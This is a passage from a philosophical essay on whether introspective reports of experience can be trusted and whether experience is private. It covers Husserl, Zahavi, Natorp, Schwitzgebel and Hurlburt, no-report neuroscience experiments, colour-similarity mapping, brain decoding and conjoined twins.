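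It is also puzzling how a conversation in June could settle what a concert was like in May. The philosopher Arthur Danto observed that later events do make new descriptions of earlier ones true. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, but nobody in 1618 could have known to describe it that way. Similarly, the violinist may later be able to say truly that this was the evening when he began to trust the quartet. That distinction is new and correct, but it concerns the evening's place in his life and does not change how the evening felt. If the compromise also covers felt details, its defenders have to say either that the June conversation changed something in May, which is hard to believe, or that it gave him a more definite memory of an experience that was and remains vague.

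The second option seems preferable. On this view, the description can add distinctions to the violinist's present memory and understanding of the concert, and perhaps to how he hears the next one, but it does not complete the original experience after the fact.

Pragmatists will think both sides of this argument assume too much. The American pragmatist John Dewey described inquiry as turning an indeterminate situation into a determinate one, which sounds much like the compromise. But he used "situation" to mean a person together with her surroundings, before anyone has divided it into what is in her mind and what is in the world. A pragmatist can therefore agree with Bitbol and Petitmengin that descriptions do not copy anything, but ask why they still treat lived experience as a subject's own domain that science needs special first-person methods to study.

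Bitbol and Petitmengin try to avoid picturing introspection as an inner eye looking at inner objects. They describe it as closer to touch, an intimate contact with experience. Butler, in *Introspective Knowledge of Experience and Its Role in Consciousness Studies*, objects that this still assumes two things, a knower and something the knower is close to. His "existential constitution" model is meant to remove that division from our knowledge of our own experience. If living through the sip is already a way of knowing what it is like, the drinker had that knowledge before anyone asked her a question, though she may not be able to put it into words or use it later to check her report. Pragmatists object to a different division, the one between the drinker and the cup.

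Varela partly agrees with the pragmatists. He wrote that the reduction opens into a field where it becomes "less and less obvious how to distinguish between subject and object". He still called experience personal, which a pragmatist can easily explain, since the drinker, not her friend, drank the coffee. A pragmatist has a harder time explaining what the interviewer is after when he asks the drinker to leave the cup and the table aside and attend only to how the taste appears.

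## The view that the experience is already there, and reports uncover or distort it

Most people would assume that a sip of coffee tasted some particular way before an interviewer asked the drinker to attend to its taste. If so, the drinker's report can be right or wrong, much as a description of a room can. People who accept this can still disagree about how accurate reports usually are. Some think a careful person can bring out what was already in the experience, while others think that examining an experience or putting it into words distorts it. If the drinker reports a bitterness at the end of the sip, both groups deny that describing the bitterness created it.

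Husserl held a strong version of the shared assumption. As Bitbol and Petitmengin explain, he thought that people can be wrong about a physical thing because they only ever see part of it, but that an experience has no hidden side, so it is as it appears. A woman who sees a cup across the room may walk over and find a cardboard cut-out, but she will not find that it never looked like a cup to her. This is plausible about the moment of looking, but descriptions come later and depend on reflection, so Husserl also had to show that people can trust reflection.

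### Can anyone consistently doubt reflection?

Husserl replied that people who doubt reflection already claim to know what experience is like without it. For example, a man who says his anger weakens whenever he attends to it is relying on his memory of how angry he was before. According to *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* (2020), Husserl thought all genuine scepticism defeats itself in this way, by using what it denies. He also saw that doubts about observing oneself extend to every kind of reflection, including his own.

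The reply works against someone who claims to know that reflection always distorts, but not against someone who merely suspects that it sometimes does. A hiker whose maps put the same bridge in different places has good reason to distrust them, even if she doesn't own a correct one. Similarly, the angry man may trust his memory that he was angrier a minute ago but doubt its finer details. So Husserl shows that people cannot do without reflection altogether, but not that the drinker is right about the sides of the tongue.

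Bitbol and Petitmengin use the same reply to argue that researchers should stop talking about what an experience was like before reflection. Husserl held the more moderate view that reflection disentangles and articulates what the earlier experience already contained implicitly.

### How reflection could change an experience and still be true to it

Dan Zahavi defends Husserl's position and illustrates it with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A man has been reading all day and is trying to finish a book late at night. His eyes hurt, but he is absorbed in the book and does not attend to the pain. He experiences the pain as words that seem to tremble on the page and as growing irritability. Then he stops and notices that his eyes ache.

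Sartre calls the man's reflection "pure" if it brings out only what he was already living through. In everyday, "impure" reflection, he also joins the separate twinges into one continuing pain and thinks of it as a state he is in. He may end up using a doctor's word for it, such as glaucoma, and by then he is describing his eyes more or less as somebody else would.

Zahavi accepts that even faithful reflection changes the experience. When a man absorbed in a book reflects on an ache, the ache stands out, its parts become easier to tell apart, and he is no longer absorbed in the book. Husserl admitted this too, and reflection would be pointless if it merely repeated the experience. But such a change need not add anything foreign. When someone attends to a thing at the edge of her visual field, it becomes clearer without turning into a different thing.

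Zahavi thinks comparing reflection to attention helps only up to a point. The sore eyes were not a second object in the background beside the book. Attention also modifies a single experience, whereas reflection, in his view, is a new experience directed at an earlier one. By reflecting, the man gains detail and loses his absorption in the book, but his report must still be faithful to what he lived through.

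This explains how a report could be faithful, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular report is. Sartre said little about how anyone achieves pure reflection, though he did say that it never surprises us, since it only makes explicit what was already familiar. The drinker may well feel that familiarity on saying "at the sides of the tongue", but people also feel it about false memories.

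The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* describes reflection as taking a perspective one order removed from a pain or a thought, and notes that a person can report an experience without much reflection. "Ow, my tooth" is one such report. Whether reflection distorts experience therefore matters mainly for detailed descriptions, and much less for judging whether someone is in pain.

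### Zahavi's dispute with Petitmengin and Bitbol

Petitmengin expressed reservations about Zahavi's description of reflection in her introduction to a 2009 journal issue she edited on Varela's legacy, and, with Bitbol, in *The validity of first-person descriptions as authenticity and coherence*. Butler quotes her as denying that someone who reflects on a pain must be in a separate mental state directed at it. She and Bitbol hold that people become aware of an experience by reducing their distance from it. Zahavi answered in *Varieties of reflection* (2011) and claimed that their own proposal contained ambiguities. Petitmengin and Bitbol responded in *On pure reflection*, which groups his objections into those about what reflection is, what language does in a report, and how phenomenology differs from introspection.

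Whether someone sipping coffee can be wrong about her experience depends on what reflection is. If reflection is a second experience directed at the first, she has something to get right and could get it wrong. If reflection is one experience that widens to include more of itself, there is no gap between the reflection and the experience where an error could arise. But then it is hard to say what she would be doing wrong if she described the coffee as sweet.

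The two sides are closer on language, since both deny that putting an experience into words must distort it. Zahavi, like Merleau-Ponty, argues that articulating an experience can complete it. Bitbol and Petitmengin argue in their 2013 paper that nobody can compare the words with an experience untouched by description. So Zahavi still judges a report by its faithfulness to the experience, while Bitbol and Petitmengin judge it by how well it fits with what people do around it, which they call performative coherence.

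Husserl insisted that phenomenology was not introspection. According to Bitbol and Petitmengin, he objected that introspection treats an experience as an inner thing separate from the observer, that it can go wrong like any empirical inquiry, and that it deals with single events while phenomenology looks for invariants. They reply that introspection as they practise it is a state of broadened awareness rather than an inward stare, and they suggest calling it "coreflection". This redefinition answers the objection about inner things, but introspection still deals with single events, and some researchers think that is where to begin.

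### Catching a moment at random

Russell Hurlburt distrusts nearly all general statements people make about their own experience. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, participants carry a beeper that sounds at random times. They make notes only about the last moment before each beep, and he interviews them about those notes within a day. He wants to study what he calls pristine experience, meaning experience as it naturally occurs, before any attempt to observe it has disturbed it.

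Hurlburt and Stuart (2014), in *Grounding the science of inner experience in the apprehension of phenomena*, explain what this is meant to replace. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. Other philosophers have since discussed his thought along the way that whoever was spilling sugar was making a mess. Hurlburt and Stuart point out that he must have been walking for a minute or so, and that his mind probably wandered to ketchup, other shoppers and an argument with his editors. They admit that they invented these details, but complain that the philosophers' version is also invented and that nobody noticed.

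In one of their examples, a participant called Melanie was walking to her car when the beeper sounded. She was dimly aware of walking, and of the car as a big black shape without details. Mostly she was aware of feeling foggy and worried. She felt the worry behind her eyes, as a heaviness around the brow, and she was also observing her own fogginess. Hurlburt draws on many samples like this to make distinctions that people seldom make unprompted. He says that speaking to oneself silently and hearing one's own voice inwardly are as different as talking into a tape recorder and listening to the playback.

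The random beep prevents participants from picking moments that suit their theories and gives them only seconds to forget. It also avoids leading questions about when a taste began or where it was, at least until the interview. But much of the detail appears in the interview, when the participant is working from a few notes. If Hurlburt asked Melanie where she felt the worry, her answer "behind the eyes" is open to the same doubt as "at the sides of the tongue".

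Melanie's self-observation raises another problem. She may often watch herself, or wearing a beeper may have taught her to. If the beeper did teach her, the method had already changed the experience it was meant to record in its natural state.

### Comte: nobody can split in two

If Melanie's report is accurate, she was doing something that the French philosopher Auguste Comte had declared impossible. In 1830 he argued that a person who is reasoning cannot also watch the reasoning, because the same organ would be both observer and observed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises a similar doubt when he asks whether there could be a kind of vision that sees no colours but only itself.

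The German philosopher Franz Brentano agreed that giving one's full attention to a mental event makes it vanish. But he thought people can notice the event in passing while they attend to something else, as an astronomer observing a planet may notice that the telescope is trembling. John Stuart Mill replied to Comte that we can attend to an experience through memory just after it happens. Hurlburt's participants do roughly what Mill suggested. They are busy with something else until the beep, so they don't have to observe an experience while having it.

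Comte's argument about organs therefore counts only against observing an experience fully while having it. His second complaint does not depend on any theory of the mind's organs. He said that two thousand years of inner observation had produced almost as many results as there were observers. Memory and sideways noticing do not explain this disagreement.

### Natorp: describing an experience kills it

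Paul Natorp, a German philosopher in the Kantian tradition, thought the problem was more basic than divided attention. Zahavi (2007), in *A Question of Method*, finds two objections in Natorp's 1912 *Allgemeine Psychologie* ("General Psychology").

One concerns reflection. Natorp used "object" for whatever someone can be aware of and describe, and "subject" for the one who is aware of it. When the drinker examines her tasting, she makes it an object. The subject is now the person doing the examining, whom she is not examining, and if she tries to, the same thing will happen again. She only ever examines what used to be part of her living experience.

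On this view, words can also distort an experience because they are general. "Bitter" covers coffee, aspirin and dandelion leaves, so a coffee drinker who calls a sip bitter groups it with these and leaves out whatever made it that particular sip. Natorp thought that even pointing at an experience would artificially halt a continuous stream. He compared the result to an anatomist's specimen, which is dead before the study begins.

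He proposed that psychology start from the lifeless descriptions and work backwards, reuniting what analysis had separated, though he accepted that nobody would ever fully recover the original experience.

Martin Heidegger, then Husserl's assistant, told his students in 1919 that Natorp had raised the only scientifically serious objections to phenomenology so far. *How to investigate subjectivity* (Zahavi, 2003) follows Heidegger's response through the lectures of the next three years. Heidegger largely agreed that stepping back to look at an experience brings it to a halt. But he argued that Natorp's reconstruction is also theoretical, so it gets no closer to living experience. And since Natorp denied that anyone has access to the original experience, he could not tell a good reconstruction from a bad one. Nor could he know that reflection transforms experience, a point Husserl had already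 made in reply.

Heidegger rejected Natorp's assumption that language always turns what it describes into an object. He thought that people already understand their experience as they live through it, and that their ordinary expressions grow out of this understanding. Someone who splutters "that's bitter!" is expressing a taste without stepping back to classify it. On this view, a philosopher can develop such expressions without imposing anything on the experience. Heidegger contrasted this "hermeneutical" approach with Husserl's reflection. Zahavi seems right that it is really a form of reflection, since Heidegger still asks people to notice what they normally live through without noticing. Heidegger also came to believe that people tend to hide from themselves what their lives are like, so he could not assume that a description is accurate merely because it comes naturally.

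Even without Heidegger's reply, Natorp's objection about words is weaker than it looks, because a general word can leave things out and still be true, as "bitter" can be of the sip. If, as his objection about reflection holds, every description falsifies the living experience, then "bitter" and "late, and at the sides" are both false, but "sweet" is surely worse. To say so, Natorp has to allow that some descriptions are nearer the truth than others, and the practical question is then how near a careful person can get.

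### What Titchener was complaining about

Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell, wrote in 1912 that introspection "adds, subtracts, and distorts", but he was defending introspection. In the surrounding passage, which Bitbol and Petitmengin quote, he means that it distorts the stimulus. If an experimenter flashes fourteen dots and the observer reports twelve, the report is wrong about the dots but may still describe exactly how the display looked. Titchener trained observers to describe the look and ignore the dots, and his school called confusing the two the "stimulus error".

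This defends the observer's report but makes it hard to check, because the experimenter can count the dots but cannot count how many there seemed to be. Occasionally, an experiment can provide a partial check. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. They usually said that they had seen all of it, yet they could name only about four letters. When Sperling instead asked for a single line, picked at random, they could name three or four of its letters. They had evidently taken in far more than they could list, and the philosopher Ned Block concludes that their claim to have seen the whole grid was more accurate than their short lists suggested.

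Bitbol and Petitmengin draw the practical lesson from this that people report better when asked a focused question about a task they can do well. The experiment shows that the letters were briefly available, but not quite that people had experienced each one as a definite letter before the request for a particular line directed their attention. The drinker's interviewer and a sceptic would disagree about that kind of detail.

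### Schwitzgebel: wrong about what is going on now

Most of the doubts so far concern memory or stepping back from an experience. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong about basic features of the experiences they are currently having. *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* sets out three forms of his argument, based on error, variation and uncertainty.

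A demonstration Dennett likes to use shows what such an error would be. Most people think their visual field is clear and detailed nearly to its edges. But if someone stares straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side at arm's length, she will see it move long before she can tell its colour or suit, which she can't do until the card is surprisingly close to the centre. Many people who try this say they had been mistaken about how they see.

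There are two ways to resist the conclusion. First, when people said that they saw clearly all round, they may have meant that they find detail wherever they look, which is true. They would then have made Titchener's stimulus error, not a false report of experience. Second, anyone who concludes from the card that her experience was blurry all along is trusting what she noticed when she looked more carefully. So the demonstration shows that casual reports are poor only by assuming that careful ones are better.

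The argument from variation is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel's best-known example concerns dreams. In the 1950s researchers commonly took dreams to be mostly black and white, though writers before and since have assumed that people dream in colour. Either dreams lost their colour for a few decades, while cinema and television also lacked it, or many people were wrong about their dreams. Schwitzgebel can conclude that some reports were wrong without knowing which, so Husserl's question (how do you know what it was like before?) does not undermine his argument. But the argument assumes that the dreams themselves stayed much the same, and someone who thinks that descriptions shape experience would reject this. If people who grew up with black-and-white films came to dream in black and white, the reports from each period were correct.

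Uncertainty is the least dramatic of the three. When someone is asked whether there is anything it is like to think, beyond any words and pictures that go through her head, she may try hard and still be unable to say. If experience had no hidden side, the question should be easy.

*Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* concludes that the only plausible doubt is one that comes in degrees, and that Husserl's method has the tools to reduce it, such as setting assumptions aside, varying the experience in imagination and comparing results with other people. The conclusion about degrees fits the evidence well, but only a comparison could show whether people who use these tools make fewer mistakes. In a similar spirit, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel went through Melanie's samples together in a 2007 book. Schwitzgebel remained much more doubtful than Hurlburt about how far to believe her.

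### Thoughts without images

The most famous disagreement between careful observers began in the first years of the twentieth century, when psychologists at Würzburg and Cornell disputed whether people can have thoughts without images. Oswald Külpe's group at Würzburg gave people small tasks, such as saying the first word that came to mind in response to another, and asked what had happened in between. People sometimes reported a definite thought with no picture, word or sensation attached. Titchener's observers at Cornell never found such thoughts. Each laboratory criticised the other's methods, and neither gave way. The American psychologist John B. Watson concluded from the dispute that psychology should study behaviour instead of consciousness.

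The sceptics think training had contaminated the data. The historian Kurt Danziger observed that differences of theory could easily take on the form of "differences in the data themselves". Titchener believed that all thinking was made up of sensations and images, and his students reported finding them.

Hurlburt and his colleague Christopher Heavey later argued that the two laboratories' data had not differed much. Titchener wrote of elusive processes that seem to hold the whole meaning of a situation in a nutshell, which is much like what the Würzburg observers reported. Titchener's laboratory counted these as faint sensations, while the Würzburg laboratory counted them as thoughts with no sensory content. Some of Hurlburt's own participants, who have no stake in the dispute, also describe thinking something specific without words or images.

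Bitbol and Petitmengin conclude that observers should describe how an experience went and leave out what sort of thing it was. Scientists in other fields do the same when they fall back on descriptions that nobody present disputes. This is good advice, and on the later reading the observers were not simply inventing things. But this helps introspection less than its defenders hope. Whether a thought has any sensory content is about as basic a question as one can ask about it, yet highly practised people examined their own thoughts for years and could not settle it, which is the uncertainty Schwitzgebel describes.

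The agreement at the lower level also has more than one explanation. The two laboratories may have uncovered a common feature of thinking. Or the thoughts may have been neither clearly sensory nor clearly non-sensory until training made them sensory at Cornell and non-sensory at Würzburg.

### Verdicts on the sip

Zahavi would say that "bitter" and "late, and at the sides" can both be true of the same sip of coffee, and that the second brings out more of what the drinker experienced. Hurlburt would prefer to have had a beeper sound as the drinker swallowed. He would want to know whether the drinker's notes mentioned the lateness or whether it came up only after ten minutes of questions about timing. Natorp would say that neither description captured the taste as it was lived. Schwitzgebel would allow that the longer description might be true, but he would give little weight to the drinker's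 confidence in it.

All of them think the experience of the sip already had a definite character before the drinker described it. Someone who thinks that describing an experience gives it new distinctions can agree with them about "bitter", since the drinker would have rejected "sweet" at once, but disagree about "late". On this view, the experience had no definite timing until the questions gave it one, so "late" was neither a discovery nor a mistake.

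The difference would matter if the drinker had met another interviewer first and had said, just as sincerely, that the bitterness came all at once. Zahavi and Schwitzgebel would both have to say that at least one answer is wrong. Zahavi could hope that better questions would show which one, while Schwitzgebel would take the conflict as a reason to trust neither. But if the timing was indefinite, both answers may be as good as any answer could be, and an interviewer who kept asking which was correct would be pressing the drinker to make something up.

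## Is verbal report the only way to another person's experience?

When two interviewers get different answers about the same sip of coffee, a third interview may not resolve the difference. Evidence other than the drinker's description would help more. Facial expressions provide a little, but researchers have looked for finer evidence in eye movements, brain scans and ratings of how alike things look. Some philosophers have gone further and asked whether two people could share a single experience.

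Pupil measurements and brain waves, like scans for pain, can indicate an experience only after someone has matched them with experiences, usually by asking people. This is called the calibration problem. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014) wrote that because "conscious experience is private", researchers need a subjective report to determine whether someone consciously saw a stimulus. They also studied people who saw stimuli without having to report them, and counted those people as conscious of the stimuli because they could easily say what they saw whenever asked.

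### Experiments in which nobody reports

Binocular rivalry, the switching between two images that Logothetis studied in monkeys, also happens when one eye is shown stripes moving left and the other is shown stripes moving right. The eyes drift along with the stripes the person currently sees, jump back and drift again, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If one set of stripes is brighter, the pupils also shrink slightly when the person starts to see that set. In *Perceptual Rivalry*, Naber, Frässle and Einhäuser introduced both reflexes as objective measures of rivalry, and also had people use a joystick to report what they saw.

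In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used these reflexes in a brain scanner. Earlier scans had found activity in the front of the brain when perception switched, and some researchers thought this activity was essential to the experience. But the people in those scans had been reporting the switches. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review, Frässle's group first showed that the eye movements matched what people said they saw. They then compared people who reported each switch with people who only watched, using the reflex to time the switches. As a control they played recordings in which the picture itself changed. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the frontal activity linked to rivalry almost disappeared when people only watched, while activity further back in the brain remained. The group concluded that the frontal activity came from introspecting and reporting,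 and did not drive the switches.

Naber, who had worked on the experiment, and Brascamp describe the frontal activity more cautiously as strongly diminished in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (2015). However, *An active role of inferior frontal cortex* (2021) reports that disrupting part of the frontal lobe with magnetic pulses made people's experience of an ambiguous image slower to update. So the front of the brain may do something for perception even if much of its activity in the earlier scans came from pressing the button.

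Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the neural correlates of perceptual awareness and post-perceptual processing*, tested a different candidate, the P3b, a slow electrical wave that appears fairly late after people notice a stimulus. Many researchers had treated it as a signature of consciousness. The team flashed pictures of animals and objects, and hid some of them by showing other patterns just before and after. People reported what they had seen on only half of the trials. Visible pictures produced a robust P3b when people reported and none when they didn't. Hatamimajoumerd et al. (2022), in *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm*, used a similar design in a scanner and had the people who were not reporting count green disks.

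A person counting green disks may see the animals less well than a person looking out for animals. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) found in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* that people's experience of the pictures was indeed degraded when they didn't have to report them. In a second experiment, however, the degradation didn't affect the size of the P3b, so it can't explain why the P3b vanished.

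Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, went furthest in doing without reports. They showed faces so faint that people noticed about half of them, and asked for reports only about faces in some parts of the screen. When people reported seeing a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more and their eyes made fewer tiny jumps. The researchers then used a computer program to sort the unreported faces into seen and unseen based on such eye responses. An early brain wave, about a fifth of a second after the face appeared, was equally strong for seen faces with and without a report, but later waves were much larger with a report. Some activity in frontal and parietal areas remained without a report, which counts against taking Frässle's result as evidence that the front of the brain is involved only in reporting.

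These experiments bear on privacy in the knowledge sense, but only on coarse questions. An observer who watches someone's eyes can know, from moment to moment, which of two patterns that person is seeing without being told, but learns nothing about how the stripes look to that person. Block (2019) says the dispute about the front and the back of the brain is really about whether consciousness is cognitive or perceptual. Even without a button to press, people may still notice a switch between the patterns and think about it.

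### Was report only the first way in?

Each of these measures initially depended on people's reports. Frässle's group trusted the eye movements because they agreed with what people said, and Kronemer's group used reports to identify the pupil responses of people who had seen a face. Someone might conclude that reports are still the only way to learn about another person's experience and that the reflexes only duplicate them.

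The history of the thermometer suggests that verbal report is not the only way to learn about another person's experience. People first trusted thermometers because the liquid rose when the air felt warmer. But thermometer readings matched one another better than people's judgments did, and people came to trust the instrument over their own sense of warmth. For example, a deep cellar feels cool in July and warm in January, though a thermometer in it hardly moves.

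A measure of experience could follow the same course if it sometimes corrected reports, and there are small examples. People had typically described rivalry as all-or-nothing, one picture or the other, but Naber and colleagues argue from the reflexes that awareness changes gradually. Such corrections are limited because nobody has a theory of experience comparable to the theory of heat, which eventually explained why the cellar felt cool. Without such a theory, a researcher who finds that pupils and reports disagree has to decide which to believe.

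Calibrating a program on people's reports also passes on some of their mistakes. Suppose people regularly say "I saw nothing" after a very faint glimpse of a face. A program that learns from their answers will classify those faces as unseen, however many examples it gets. It can average out slips, because they don't all go the same way, but it can't find a kind of experience that people never report.

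People can recognise some experiences in others before any verbal report. Adults can teach Wittgenstein's crying child to talk about pain only because they already recognise that the child is in pain. They therefore rely on the child's expressions to teach the words before anyone can use those words to calibrate an instrument. This works for pain and joy, which have natural expressions. The moment when a drinker begins to taste bitterness has none, so the first evidence of it probably does have to come from what the drinker says.

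### Matching colours without their names

A person can reveal a good deal about an experience without describing it, by saying how alike two experiences are. In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate online how different pairs of colours looked, using a set of 93 colours. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. From each pool they made a map on which every colour is a point, and colours that look more different lie further apart.

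The usual way to compare two such maps assumes that red on one corresponds to red on the other, which is the very thing in question. Kawakita and colleagues took the labels off and had a program look for the pairing of points that best preserved the distances. Let D_ij be the distance between colours i and j on one map, D′_kl the distance between colours k and l on the other, and Γ_ik the share of point i that the program assigns to point k. Apart from a term that helps the search, the program tries to make this sum as small as possible over all i, j, k and l:

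Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

The sum is small when colours far apart on one map are matched to points equally far apart on the other. The researchers put the labels back only afterwards, then counted how often a colour was matched to its own counterpart. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups and averaged the results.

| Groups compared | Best match is the right colour | Right colour among the best three | Right colour among the best five |
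|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with typical colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One typical, one colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Colour-blind people's maps match each other but not the maps of people with typical vision. Most of the colour-blind people probably had trouble with red and green, and the reds and greens lie close together on their maps. An ordinary comparison with the labels left on would have understated the difference between the groups, since in one example the distances on a typical map and a colour-blind map still had a correlation of 0.66.

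The result counts against the inverted spectrum, the story of the brother whose colours are swapped. That story requires a map that looks the same after the swap. If the map were symmetrical in this way, the program would have found the swapped pairing as good as the correct one. It did not, and most of its errors were close neighbours of the right colour. If a brother had his sister's colours in a different arrangement, his ratings should therefore reveal it.

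An inverted person should be detectable if someone collected enough of his ratings. The study compared groups, so a handful of inverted people among 128 would go unnoticed in the pooled data. Masafumi Oizumi, who led the work with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, told the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that "we could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

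Even if the brother's similarity ratings matched his sister's perfectly, he might see a set of colours she has never seen, with the same likenesses among them. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen argues against some of the publicity for the research that a person who sees red differently from someone else may see every other colour differently too, leaving the structure the same. Kawakita and colleagues agree that a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. They had used the same method to align people's colour judgements with those of a large language model, and they do not conclude that the model sees red. A philosopher who thinks the look of red is nothing more than its relations to other experiences could take the match to show that the brother and sister have the same experience. The ratings can't establish that view,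 because people who accept it and people who reject it would give the same ones.

This method still relies on reports, since a rating is a report, but nobody has to describe the look of red in words. It also provides part of what Frege thought impossible, a way to compare two people's impressions without one person having both. He was wrong that the pattern of similarities among impressions can't be compared between people, but the ratings don't answer his question about whether the impressions themselves are the same. Raleigh's sense of privacy depends on such comparisons, so in that sense people's colour experiences are less private than they were, though not entirely public.

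### Pictures and sentences from brain scans

Brain decoding seems to offer a more direct route. Researchers record someone's brain activity and use a program to work out what the person is seeing or imagining. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, scanned six people while they watched short videos. A language model had turned captions written by other people into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and Horikawa fitted a simple model to predict these numbers from a person's brain activity. For a new video, the program started from a meaningless placeholder and replaced words over a hundred rounds, keeping the versions whose numbers were closest to those predicted from the brain. The resulting sentences were good enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half of the time. When people only recalled a video, the success rate was nearly 40 per cent for the best subjects. Guessing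 would succeed 1 per cent of the time.

When people in the scanner watched videos, the researcher did not need them to report anything, because he knew what was on the screen. Of all the methods here, this comes nearest to avoiding the calibration problem, but only because it is calibrated to the video instead of the experience. The program decodes information about the video from brain activity, and a brain may hold information that the person does not experience. Horikawa calls the method an interpretive interface, not a readout. Because the annotators had described what was visible, the sentences rarely mention impressions or feelings. He suggests that training on the subjects' own reports might bring the output closer to what they experienced.

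The neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels trained a program on scans of 15 people looking at colours, then predicted which colours a second group was seeing, according to Slashdot's *Different People's Brains Process Colors in the Same Way*. *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?* (Puiu, 2025) presents their work as an answer to the old question of whether red looks the same to different people. Different people's visual areas evidently respond to colours in similar ways, which makes hidden differences in wiring less likely. But a defender of the inverted spectrum will ask how anyone knows that similar responses feel alike.

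Imagined pictures are harder, because only the person imagining has the picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of the field, finds that researchers always score the output against a stand-in, such as the word used to prompt the person or a picture that person saw earlier. Across five decoders, people judging the output chose the right picture between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points less often when the subject had imagined it than when the subject had seen it. The accuracy of one decoder, MindEye2, fell from about 76 per cent to chance on simple shapes. A newer one, *MIRAGE*, which also uses the meaning of the picture as a guide, lost only 5.9 points. In *AVID* (2026), a data set in which sounds prompt the images, no single picture is the correct answer.

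Another risk is that the picture comes mostly from the image generator. Modern generators can produce a convincing photograph from almost no input, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers got convincing results from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and keeping the best. Sceptics about interviews worry that the interviewer supplies the detail in a report, and the generator can likewise supply the detail in a picture.

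Zhang and colleagues describe a study of people with aphantasia, who say they can't form mental images. A program could tell what they were trying to imagine from activity in early visual cortex, as well as it could for other people. But their brain activity while imagining did not resemble the activity of seeing, whereas other people's did. Either they have faint images they don't notice, or their brains hold the information without any image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what a program can decode may differ from what a person experiences. That conclusion depends on believing people who report having no images, as researchers still do when decoding results conflict with reports.

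In October 2026, PCWPlus' *„Gondolatolvasó” AI-t dolgoztak ki kutatók, ami rekonstruálja az emlékképeinket* described Brain-IT, a system from the Weizmann Institute in Israel that reconstructs pictures people are looking at. Its developers hope to make dreams visible, according to Diemer (2026), in *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn*. If they succeed, they will be able to check the dream pictures only against what people say on waking.

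### Having the same experience

An observer can learn about another person's experience from eye movements, ratings and scans, but the experience still belongs to that person. In *Mindmelding* (2012), the American philosopher William Hirstein challenged the idea that an experience can belong to only one person. In his account, conscious perceptions and sensations arise towards the back of the brain, and executive areas at the front produce the self that attends to them and acts on them. Bundles of nerve fibres connect the two regions. Hirstein thinks that if a surgeon could run such a connection from the back of the sister's brain to the front of her brother's, the brother would feel her toothache. On this view, nobody else feels it now only because of the way brains are currently wired, which can change.

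If he is right, more than one person can have a given pain. The argument that experiences are secret because each belongs to only one person would then be in difficulty too, since the brother with the cable could make the side-by-side comparison that Frege and Raleigh rule out.

Dennett's worry about cables applies here, however. Nothing the brother felt would show whether the link had carried his sister's ache faithfully or his brain had made a new ache out of her signals. To check the link, the two would have to compare their verbal reports. The ache might still be hers, but joining two brains would not by itself prove that the joined people share an experience.

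The nearest real case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters joined at the head. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* describes brain images showing a thin line between their brains, which their neurosurgeon called a thalamic bridge. He believes it links one girl's thalamus, a relay station for most of the senses, to the other's. Before the twins left hospital, their parents noticed that a pacifier in one baby's mouth would stop the other from crying, according to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*. Later each girl, with her eyes covered, could say where someone was touching the other.

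These observations come largely from family, doctors and journalists. In *best of both worlds* (2010), Mind Hacks wondered why nobody had tested the twins' shared perception, and remarked that children's special abilities often seem to vanish in formal psychological tests. Even good tests would leave the main question open, as the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020). If someone pinches Krista and both girls feel it, there may be one pain that both have, or two similar pains with one cause, as two radios can play the same broadcast, and the girls would say the same things in either case.

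Cochrane's answer relies on how brains work. They process a given content locally, in areas specialised for it, and don't seem to copy it to a central place where it becomes conscious. So if Krista's brain processes the pinch and Tatiana is aware of it, Tatiana's brain need not make a second version. It can draw on the processing in Krista's brain, in which case there is most likely one experience with two subjects.

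The argument's weak point is the position of the bridge. The thalamus passes signals on to the cortex, so the signal from a pinch could travel from Krista's thalamus into both girls' brains, and each brain would then process it locally. By the same principle, there would then be two pains. Whether this happens is partly a question of anatomy, and a study of where the activity arises in each brain could make one answer more likely. Even if the processing happened at a single site, some philosophers would deny that the girls shared a pain, because they think what a pain is like depends on everything else in a person's mind at the time. Krista may be frightened, for example, and Tatiana merely annoyed. Cochrane could reply that the girls share the pain and differ in how they react to it, but it is not always clear where a pain ends and the reaction begins.

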